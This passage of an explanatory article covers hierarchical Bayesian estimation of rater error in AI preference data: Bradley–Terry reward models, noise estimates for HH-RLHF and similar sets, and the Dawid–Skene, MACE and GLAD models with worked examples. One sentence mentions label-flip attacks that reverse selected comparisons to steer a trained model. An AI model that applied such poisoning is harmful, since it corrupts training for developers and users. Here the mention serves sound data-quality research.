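# Estimating each rater's error in AI feedback data with hierarchical Bayesian models

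## Rater error in the feedback that trains AI

A hierarchical Bayesian model of rater error estimates how often, and in what way, each rater gives wrong labels. It combines the rater's own record with an estimate, drawn from everyone's labels, of how raters behave in general. A rater may be a person or a language model, called an AI judge. Developers collect these labels to train and evaluate AI systems. Most are preference comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

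### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers begin with a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate written demonstrations. Many of the qualities they want next, such as tact or safety, are hard to capture in one correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers one model's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa, to another's, Jacob Zuma.

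From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model so that its responses get higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model.

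A wrong label pushes the scores in the wrong direction. Suppose nine in ten careful raters would prefer response A, but one label in five is reversed at random. A then wins 74% of the time in the data, and the fitted gap between the scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. A still scores higher, but reversals that always favour the longer answer can change which response wins.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the harm from preference noise by adding it to training data. They treated one reward model's preferences as correct, reversed a chosen share of them, and used DPO to tune models for summarisation and dialogue. They then measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the tuned model's response beat the untuned model's. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the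 win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The three types of noise they tried were about equally damaging at equal rates, but all three produced errors that favoured no style of answer, so the result is weak evidence about biased raters.

Whether a model learns the wrong labels depends on how it is trained. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, split the expected training loss on an item into two parts. If the label is wrong with probability $\rho$, a share $1-\rho$ of the loss falls as the model fits the true preference and a share $\rho$ falls as it fits the error, so a reward model that keeps minimising the total tends to memorise mistakes. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, found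 little memorisation after a single pass of DPO over HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The tuned model agreed with the recorded choice on 71% of clean comparisons but on only 41% of those whose labels an AI judge had faulted. Some of this disagreement with the faulted labels is unsurprising, because the same base model had helped to select the comparisons that the judge examined. Correcting the faulted labels and retraining raised test accuracy from 68.45% to 68.96%.

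Rater errors also distort evaluation. Chatbot Arena is a public site that ranks models by visitors' preferences. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took votes from the site and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking.

### Kinds of rater error

Feedback data can be arranged in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item to be labeled, such as a pair of responses. Most cells are empty because each rater sees only a small part of the items. Some datasets also don't identify the raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that rater identifiers are not reliably available, and without them nobody can distinguish ten errors by one rater from one error by each of ten raters.

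Raters make different kinds of errors, which call for different remedies. The table below uses invented percentages for raters who label messages "harmful" or "harmless". Statisticians call such a breakdown of one rater's answers by true label a confusion matrix.

| Rater | Says "harmful" when the message is harmful | Says "harmful" when the message is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with random slips | 90% | 10% |
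| Biased towards "harmful" | 95% | 40% |
| Ignores the message | 70% | 70% |
| Opposes on purpose | 10% | 90% |

Random errors are the simplest to model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater either reads a comparison carefully or chooses at random. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add a variant in which a less committed rater acts as if the responses were closer in quality, and so makes more mistakes on close comparisons than on obvious ones. AI judges are inconsistent too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two models compared research ideas on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, then compared them again with the order reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdict in up to 11% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in up to about 20%.

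Systematic bias shifts ratings in one direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers, a preference for fluent answers that are wrong, and standards that drift over time. Inconsistent raters can also be biased. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied 100 people who had rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their errors were not centred on the same value as everyone else's. Many raters may also share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise, but have not yet tested, that stressful working conditions could bias a whole workforce in the same direction, in which case averaging more labels would not remove the bias.

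*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) defines a spammer as a rater who ignores the item, so the probability of giving each label does not depend on the true label. A spammer's labels therefore carry no information. If a rater always answers backwards, an analyst who knows this can still use the answers by reversing them. Real attackers are more selective about which labels they reverse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that reverse a small, carefully selected set of comparisons to steer the trained model towards a target behaviour.

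### How much preference data is wrong

Published estimates of rater error range from about 1% to 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how error is measured, since estimates for the HH-RLHF dataset alone differ more than twofold.

The widely repeated estimate that 20 to 40% of preferences are noise is weak evidence of how often people err. The range appears in Gao and colleagues' paper, which counts as noise any preference that differs from a reference such as an expert's judgement. The paper cites earlier work for a rate of 19 to 37% among crowd workers comparing chatbot answers, but most of its other entries concern AI judges and reward models. Liu, Wang and colleagues also write that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets, but the four works they cite all appear among Gao and colleagues' entries for reward models.

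Other estimates come from using a model to look for suspicious labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the original labels and counted the labels that the model then contradicted. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look improbable given a model's predictions. Song and colleagues gave an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, randomly drawn comparisons, each paired with a similar one whose label seemed to conflict with it.

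| Dataset | Share of labels flagged | What flagged them |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training set | 14.9% | AI judge (Song and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF, test set | 18.4% | AI judge (Song and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF | 25% | Reward model trained on the same labels (*RLTHF*) |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 20% | Reward model trained on the same labels (*RLTHF*) |
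| SHP (human raters) | 47.8% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| UltraFeedback (AI judge) | 6.1% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| HelpSteer (human raters) | 3.6% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (people and AI) | 1.4% | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |

These figures count disagreements between a label and a model, and the model may be the one that is wrong, so they are not measured error rates. A reward model trained on biased labels will also fail to flag the bias. The 39% for HH-RLHF is probably due in part to the set-up. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training comparisons, which suggests that each response was labelled good or bad separately. A decent response that lost to an excellent one would then be labelled bad, and the model would not have the better response to compare it with. AI judges also disagree with each other. When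 Song and colleagues had two further models re-examine their test comparisons, all three models reached the same verdict on 48% of them.

Measuring rater error directly requires a standard that doesn't come from the labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that, in two sets of human preferences about a simulated robot hand, 60% and 55% of the preferences contradict the simulator's known reward. Random choices would give 50%. The raters were probably judging something other than the programmed reward, so these rates depend as much on the reward as on the raters.

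Researchers can also ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Agreement was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. If each person had a fixed preference and made errors independently each time, 68% agreement would correspond to an error rate of about 20%, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The sample is small, and a repeat test cannot detect a bias that someone holds on both occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar inconsistency in PRISM, where the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, and one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

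### Why agreement with the majority misleads

Most preference comparisons have no known answer, so a common shortcut is to score each rater by agreement with the majority. In small panels, this makes bad raters look better than they are. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time on two-way choices, and a third flips a coin. The coin-flipper agrees with the majority 66% of the time, because the third vote decides the majority whenever the other two split. An 80% rater in the same seat would score 84%, so a 30-point difference in accuracy becomes an 18-point difference in score.

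A rater who never looks at the items can reach even higher agreement where one answer is common. If nine messages in ten are harmless, answering "harmless" every time will match the other raters on most items. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this sort of filtering on two datasets whose spammers were already known from other checks. One was DICES-350, a set of safety ratings in which all 123 raters, 19 of them spammers, had labelled every item, and the other was a survey of crowd workers. They ranked raters by average agreement with others, by a disagreement-based quality score, and by MACE, a probabilistic model of rater competence. On DICES-350, filtering by agreement or MACE worked better than keeping every rater only when it removed fewer than a tenth of them. On the survey, no method worked better than keeping everyone at any setting.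 Most spammers labelled much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer each time. The filters often removed honest raters with minority views instead.

Honest raters can disagree a great deal. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students unlimited time and clear criteria for judging answers to open-ended questions, but the students' agreement was mostly little better than chance.

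Most raters can also make the same mistake. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their harm data, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts, so a rater's score on those prompts would depend on which majority was used. AI judges make this problem worse because they tend to agree with one another. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the two AI judges gave the same verdict on 82% of 150 comparisons, while two people agreed on 44%. A person on a panel with both judges would often be outvoted and look like the weak rater, regardless of who was right.

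One remedy is to include questions with settled answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend choosing ones whose answers are highly certain and whose format matches the ordinary work. Such questions take up labelling time, and raters who do well on clear cases may not do as well on close ones. The other remedy, which goes back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, is to estimate the raters' errors and the true labels together. With either method, it is difficult to estimate a rater's error from only a few labels.

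### Complete, no and partial pooling

Suppose a workforce averages 80% on check questions with two choices, and two of its raters each score 40%. One got 2 of 5 questions right, and the other got 80 of 200.

Complete pooling treats all raters as identical and estimates that both are right 80% of the time. The estimate is stable, but it is far too high for the second rater. Someone guessing at random on 200 questions would get 80 or fewer right only about 3 times in 1,000, so that rater may have misread the instructions or deliberately reversed the answers.

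A model with no pooling estimates each rater's accuracy from that rater's answers alone, so it gives the same estimate of 40% to a rater who got 80 of 200 check questions right and a rater who got 2 of 5 right. That is reasonable for the first rater, but five answers are too few to support it for the second. Someone who is right 80% of the time will get 2 or fewer out of 5 right about 6% of the time, so among 500 such raters with five check questions each, around 29 would score this low by chance.

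Partial pooling treats raters' accuracies as draws from a population and estimates that population's average and spread from everyone's labels. Each rater's estimate is a compromise between their own record and the population average, and the record counts for more as it grows. If the average is 80%, a rater who got 80 of 200 answers right keeps an estimate close to 40%. If raters are broadly alike, the estimate for a rater who got 2 of 5 right moves most of the way to 80%. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage. If raters vary widely, the estimate moves less, because 2 out of 5 is stronger evidence of a poor rater. If the rater with 5 answers really is right only 40% of the time, the estimate will be too high until more labels come in.

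## Estimating error without an answer key

The raters who scored 40% had answered check questions, but most feedback data has few or none. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed their model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for a medical setting in which several doctors take the same patient's history, their versions differ, and nobody can look up the right one. Hierarchical models of rater error build on that model.

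### The Dawid–Skene model

In the model, each item has one unobserved true label out of $K$ classes, and a share $\pi_k$ of items belongs to class $k$. In rater $j$'s confusion matrix, the entry $\theta_{jkl}$ is the probability that the rater assigns label $l$ when the true label is $k$, so each row adds up to 1.

If an item's true label were known to be $k$, the probability of the labels it received would be the product of one entry from each rater's matrix. Since the true label is unknown, the model adds up these products over all the classes, weighting each class by its frequency. Multiplying the results for all items gives the likelihood:

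$$P(\text{labels}) = \prod_{i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j \in R_i} \theta_{j k y_{ij}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the set of raters who labelled item $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave it. The product includes only observed labels, so empty cells in the table of raters and items do not affect it.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, defend this assumption by arguing that crowd workers rarely know each other and cannot see each other's answers. That rules out copying, but raters can also make the same mistake for the same reason. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, recall a project in which people marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. AI judges often share errors too.

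The model also assumes that all items with the same true label are equally easy and that the set of classes is fixed. Ratings of response quality may not meet these assumptions. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from AI judges, covers the case where quality varies continuously. The Dawid–Skene estimates then converge to the class model closest to the data, and adding more items does not remove the remaining mismatch.

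### Fitting the model in two alternating steps

Counting would give the confusion matrices if the true labels were known, and Bayes' theorem would give the probability of each true label if the confusion matrices were known. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two calculations. EM starts from a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote.

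The expectation step holds the matrices fixed and computes $q_{ik}$, the probability that item $i$ belongs to class $k$:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_{j \in R_i} \theta_{j k y_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} \pi_m \prod_{j \in R_i} \theta_{j m y_{ij}}}$$

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with two classes, which here stand for harmful and harmless messages. One message in five is harmful, and three raters label a new message.

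| Rater | Says "harmful" when the message is harmful | Says "harmful" when the message is harmless | Label for this message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The product for "harmful" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the product for "harmless" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the message is harmful is therefore 11%, although two of the three raters called it harmful. This is partly because harmful messages are rare. If the classes were equally common, the probability would still be only 34%, because raters 1 and 2 raise many false alarms and rater 3 seldom misses a harmful message.

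The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and re-estimates the matrices and class frequencies by counting:

$$\theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_j,\; y_{ij}=l} q_{ik}}{\sum_{i \in I_j} q_{ik}} \qquad\qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_{ik}$$

$I_j$ is the set of items that rater $j$ labelled, and $N$ is the total number of items. The counts are fractional, so for rater 1 the message above adds 0.11 to the count of harmful messages correctly labelled and 0.89 to the count of false alarms. The next expectation step uses the new matrices, and the procedure repeats until the estimates stop changing.

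Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure", because no round ever lowers the likelihood. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that the likelihood can have several peaks, so EM can still stop at the wrong one, depending on where it starts. They derived a more principled starting point from the way labels from three groups of raters occur together, and proved that it leads to accurate estimates when there are enough raters and items. They then compared it with the majority-vote start on five sets of crowd labels with known answers. The table gives the share of items each method labelled wrongly.

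| Task | Classes | Majority vote alone | Dawid–Skene, majority-vote start | Dawid–Skene, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 2 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 2 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Dog breeds | 4 | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Relevance of search results | 5 | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

The starting point changed the results by at most about one percentage point, while replacing the majority vote with the model reduced error by 3 to 14 points. These are ordinary annotation tasks, mostly with factual answers, so the gains may not carry over to preference comparisons.

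Sinha and colleagues made EM faster by assigning each item wholly to its most probable class instead of splitting it among the classes. Their version ran up to about eight times as fast with similar accuracy.

Small counts cause a further problem. If a rater has labelled three harmful messages and got all three right, the estimated probability that the rater misses one is zero. If this rater then labelled a message "harmless", the model would assign zero probability to it being harmful, however the other raters labelled it. Passonneau and Carpenter avoid this by adding a small fraction to every count, which is mathematically equivalent to giving the matrices a weak prior distribution.

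### Why agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem odd that labels with no answer key contain any information about who is right. The reason is easiest to see with two equally common classes and raters who each have a single accuracy $p$, the same for both classes. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}_{12} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

It helps to rescale accuracy as $a = 2p - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a coin-flipper and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Rescaling agreement in the same way, as $c_{12} = 2 \times \text{agreement}_{12} - 1$, turns the equation into a simple product:

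$$c_{12} = a_1 a_2$$

Two raters are not enough to separate the factors. If they agree on 74% of items, then $a_1 a_2 = 0.48$, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%, or about 85% each. A third rater supplies two more products, and the unwanted factors cancel:

$$\frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \frac{a_1 a_2 \cdot a_1 a_3}{a_2 a_3} = a_1^2$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The rescaled agreements are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $a_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$ and $a_1 = 0.8$. Then $a_2 = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6$ and $a_3 = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4$. The raters' accuracies, calculated without any correct answers, are 90%, 80% and 70%.

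Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that when the raters' accuracies are known, the best rule for combining their labels is a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy $p$ has weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The weights here are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If the best rater disagrees with the other two, the pair's label wins by 2.23 to 2.20 but has only a 51% probability of being correct. A plain majority vote would choose the same label but would not show how uncertain it is.

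With more than three raters, there are many possible triples. For each rater, Bonald and Combes use the two others whose labels are most strongly correlated with each other. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) instead divides the other raters into pairs, applies a three-rater calculation to each pair and combines the results in a weighted average, with a confidence interval for each rater's error rate. The choice of partners matters because the formula divides by $c_{23}$. If raters 2 and 3 are close to guessing, $c_{23}$ is close to zero, and small chance variations in the data cause large errors in the estimate. In Bonald and Combes's analysis, halving the reliability of the best available partners, as measured by $a$, multiplies the number of items needed by roughly 16.

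A single accuracy per rater is a strong assumption when one class is common. Suppose nine messages in ten are harmless, two raters are right 80% of the time on both classes, and a third answers "harmless" without reading. The third rater agrees with each of the others on 74% of messages, while they agree with each other on 68%. The formula then gives the third rater an accuracy of 90%. That figure is correct, but it gives the third rater a weight of 2.20, against 1.39 for each of the others, even though the third rater's labels carry no information. A confusion matrix shows the problem, because both of its rows have the rater answering "harmless" 100% of the time. The expectation step then ignores the rater's labels, because they multiply the probability of each class by the same number. If the classes were equally common, this rater would agree with the others half the time and get an $a$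 of zero. In preference data, randomizing the order of the two responses can make the classes equally common.

The same approach can estimate full confusion matrices, but it takes more algebra. In *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Ibrahim and Fu (2021) start with a table for each pair of raters that records how often they gave each combination of labels. Under the Dawid–Skene model, each table is the product of the two raters' confusion matrices and the class frequencies. Fitting all the tables together recovers the matrices if, for every class, some rater rarely mistakes other classes for it. The table is missing for any pair of raters who labeled no items in common.

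### The mirror solution

Changing the sign of every $a$ leaves all the products unchanged. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% therefore predict the same agreements, 74%, 66% and 62%, as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. In this mirror solution, every rater is wrong more often than right, and every estimated true label flips. Both solutions have exactly the same likelihood, so collecting more labels cannot show which is correct. With $K$ classes, any reordering of the classes gives another equally good solution, so four classes have 24 solutions. Statisticians call this label switching.

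Choosing the right solution requires something beyond the likelihood. Bonald and Combes assume that the raters' average $a$ is positive, which still allows for individual adversaries. If the third rater in the example were right only 30% of the time, they would agree with the other two on 34% and 38% of items, and the formula would correctly give a negative $a$ for that rater. Starting EM from the majority vote relies on a similar assumption, because it puts the procedure closer to the solution in which most raters are right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to AI judges, fits the model and then chooses the orientation that agrees better with the majority.

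A Bayesian version can express the same belief as a prior on the confusion matrices. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide to writing such models in the statistical language Stan, suggests a prior that, for two classes, gives raters an average accuracy of 83%. In *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) use a weaker default in their software, equivalent to about eight earlier observations, 60% of them correct. These priors are fixed in advance, whereas a hierarchical model estimates its prior from the raters' data.

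The remaining option is to include some items with known answers. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) used about five per class to find the right order of the classes. This small number is enough because the items are only used to choose between very different solutions, not to measure any rater's accuracy.

Without known answers, these methods all assume that raters are right more often than not. Passonneau and Carpenter write that with too many adversaries the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies", though they saw no adversarial labelling in their own data. For AI feedback, a more likely failure is a bias that most raters share. The model would then treat their preference as the true label and count the careful minority's labels as errors.

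### Too few labels for each cell

A confusion matrix for $K$ classes has $K^2$ cells. Each row adds up to 1, so only $K(K-1)$ of them are free to vary. That gives 2 free cells for a harmful-or-harmless label, 12 for four classes and 20 for a five-point scale. For a hundred raters using a five-point scale, the model must estimate 2,000 numbers, plus four for the class frequencies.

Real datasets often lack the labels to support this. One dataset that Paun and colleagues analysed comes from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players classify phrases in a text, for example as introducing something new or referring back to something already mentioned. The dataset has 294 players and four classes. The average player labelled 147 phrases, but a few enthusiasts did most of the labelling, and half of the players labelled 13 or fewer. For a typical player, the model must estimate 12 numbers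 from about 13 labels.

The labels also spread unevenly over the rows. A rater with 40 labels on a five-point scale has about eight per row if the classes are equally common. Even if the true labels are known, an estimate of 80% based on eight labels has a standard error of 14 percentage points. If one class makes up 5% of items, its row has only about two labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that better use of the rater's own labels cannot remove this limit, because the best achievable error depends on how many items of that class the rater has seen.

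One way out is to borrow information from other raters through a population model. The other is to describe each rater with fewer numbers.

| Model | What it estimates for each rater | Numbers per rater, 2 classes | Numbers per rater, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Full confusion matrix | 2 | 20 |
| Class-conditional Dawid–Skene | One accuracy for each true label, with errors spread evenly | 2 | 5 |
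| MACE | Credibility and a guessing habit | 2 | 5 |
| Single accuracy | One accuracy for all items | 1 | 1 |
| GLAD | Ability, plus one difficulty for each item | 1 | Two classes only |

### MACE: credibility and a guessing habit

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that a rater facing an item either tries or guesses. With probability $\theta_j$, the rater's credibility, the rater tries and always gives the true label. Otherwise the rater draws a label from a personal habit $\xi_j$, which is the same for every item:

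$$P(y_{ij} = l \mid \text{true label } k) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[l = k] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[l=k]$ is 1 when the label is correct and 0 otherwise. MACE can represent a rater who favors one label when guessing. For example, a rater who tries 60% of the time, and says "harmless" in 90% of guesses, labels 96% of harmless messages correctly but only 64% of harmful ones.

Hovy and colleagues assume that raters who try always answer correctly, though they admit that real raters make mistakes even then. They accept this simplification because a model with many parameters and no answer key can easily fit coincidences in the data. EM can settle on a poor local maximum of the likelihood, so they run it from 100 random starts and keep the best result.

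In tests on three sets of crowd labels with known answers, MACE's credibility estimates correlated with the raters' real accuracies at 0.87, 0.88 and 0.44. Each rater's average agreement with the others correlated at 0.78, 0.73 and 0.81. The 0.44 came from a task on which almost everyone was almost always right, which left few errors to learn from. Adding a fixed prior that favours very high and very low credibility raised MACE's three correlations to 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90. With so little evidence about each rater's errors, the estimates depended heavily on the prior.

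MACE's simplicity limits the kinds of error it can represent. Because credibility cannot fall below zero, the model cannot represent a rater who is reliably wrong. This removes the mirror solution, but it also means that MACE models an adversary as a guesser and cannot use the information in the reversed answers. It also cannot represent a tendency to confuse two particular classes. Paun and colleagues fitted both models to a good Phrase Detectives player, and the Dawid–Skene matrix showed that the player mistook one class for the "new" class 21% of the time. MACE gave the same player a credibility of 0.92 and a 52% chance of choosing "new" when guessing, which implies that this mistake happens only about 4% of the time.

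### GLAD: ability times item difficulty

Dawid–Skene and MACE both treat the items within a class as equally hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, give each item its own difficulty in a two-class model called GLAD:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ labels item } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}}$$

The rater's ability is $\alpha_j$, and $\beta_i$ is a positive number that is larger for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with $\beta = 1$ but 62% of the time when $\beta = 0.25$. A rater with zero ability is guessing, and one with negative ability is adversarial, choosing the wrong label more often than the right one. GLAD therefore has a mirror solution, which reverses the sign of every ability and flips every inferred label but fits the data equally well. Whitehill and colleagues discourage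 it with a prior centred on positive ability.

One test of GLAD used 50 simulated raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Good raters were right 95% of the time on hard images and bad raters 54% of the time, while everyone was right on easy ones. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and the majority vote 11.2%. The paper reports 25 good raters for every bad one, but with that mix the majority vote would almost never be wrong, so there were probably 25 bad raters for every good one. The simulation also builds in the differences in difficulty that GLAD is designed to estimate. In a test on real data, 20 crowd workers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs were the kind that signals enjoyment. GLAD matched expert labels on 78% of the photographs and the majority vote on 72%, but this test did not include Dawid–Skene.

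Item difficulty in GLAD explains some shared errors, since every rater does worse on a hard item. It cannot explain why most raters get a misleading item wrong, because an able rater's accuracy falls towards 50% but never below it. GLAD also gives each rater a single ability, so it cannot represent a rater's bias towards "harmful" or "harmless".

The product $\alpha_j \beta_i$ creates another ambiguity, because doubling every ability and halving every $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, face the same problem in a model for five-point ratings that combines rater expertise and item difficulty with a chance, as in MACE, that the rater ignores the item. They set the scale by fixing the prior on difficulty. Sparse data is harder to deal with, because each item's difficulty is estimated from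 only the few labels on that item. Paun and colleagues could not fit their models of item difficulty to the Phrase Detectives data, where half of the phrases had seven labels or fewer.

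## How the population model corrects each rater's estimate

The effect of a population model is easiest to calculate for check questions, because the developer knows the answers and can count how many each rater got right.

### The estimate when the answers are known

Suppose the raters' accuracies follow a beta distribution, the standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$p_j \sim \text{Beta}(\mu\kappa,\ (1-\mu)\kappa)$$

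The raters' mean accuracy is $\mu$, and $\kappa$ measures how similar their accuracies are. With $\mu = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 20$, accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and nine in ten raters are between 58% and 89% accurate.

A rater with accuracy $p$ gets $x$ of $n$ questions right with a probability proportional to $p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$. The beta density is proportional to $p^{\mu\kappa-1}(1-p)^{(1-\mu)\kappa-1}$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, which adds the exponents, so the result is another beta distribution, with parameters $x+\mu\kappa$ and $n-x+(1-\mu)\kappa$. Its mean is the partially pooled estimate:

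$$\hat p_j = \frac{x+\mu\kappa}{n+\kappa} = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\cdot\frac{x}{n} + \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\cdot\mu$$

The population model changes a rater's estimate as if the rater had answered $\kappa$ extra questions and got a share $\mu$ of them right. The rater's own score has weight $n/(n+\kappa)$. The table applies the formula to two raters from this population who each scored 40%.

| Record | Raw score | Weight of the rater's own record | Estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
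|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 20% | 68% | 9 points |
| 80 of 200 | 40% | 91% | 43% | 3 points |

### Where the gain comes from

If the population model is right, its typical error follows from the same algebra. Let $v = \mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)$ be the variance of accuracy across raters. The expected squared error is $v\kappa/n$ for the raw score, $v$ for an estimate that gives everyone the population mean, and $v\kappa/(n+\kappa)$ for partial pooling. The square roots, in percentage points, are:

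| Questions per rater | Raw score | Population mean for everyone | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 9.4 | 2.8 |

With five questions, partial pooling cuts the typical error by more than half. Almost all of that gain comes from the population. Ignoring the rater's answers and guessing 75% would reduce the error from 18.9 points to 9.4, and using the five answers removes only one more point.

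Partial pooling therefore keeps a developer from acting on meaningless scores, but it doesn't show who the poor raters are. After five questions, a rater who got everything wrong has an estimate of 60%, and one who got everything right has 80%, so a developer who dismissed everyone with an estimate below 60% would dismiss nobody. The rater's own record becomes as informative as the population mean at 20 questions, where $n = \kappa$. Pooling also improves most on the better of the two alternatives at that point.

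### Learning how much raters differ

The calculation so far took $\mu$ and $\kappa$ as given. A hierarchical model learns both from the scores of all the raters. Equally accurate raters would still score differently by chance, so the evidence for real differences is the variation beyond that. When every rater answers $n$ questions, the variance of their scores is:

$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{x}{n}\right) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\left(1+\frac{n-1}{\kappa+1}\right)$$

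The first factor is the variance that chance alone would produce. Suppose each rater in a large workforce answers 20 questions, and the average score is 75%. If all the raters were equally accurate, their scores would have a standard deviation of 9.7 points. The table shows what larger standard deviations imply for the two raters who scored 40%.

| Standard deviation of scores | Implied $\kappa$ | Estimate for 2 of 5 | Estimate for 80 of 200 |
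|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8 points | 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 13.4 points | 20 | 68% | 43% |
| 10.6 points | 100 | 73% | 52% |

The model estimates $\kappa$, which sets the amount of pooling, from the raters' scores, so nobody has to choose it. If those scores vary little more than they would by chance, pooling moves even an estimate based on 200 answers by 12 points.

Raters rarely answer equal numbers of questions, so in practice the model uses the full probability of every score. In this form, which Albert (2014), in *Introduction to Multilevel Modeling*, applies to sports data, the probability of each pair of values is:

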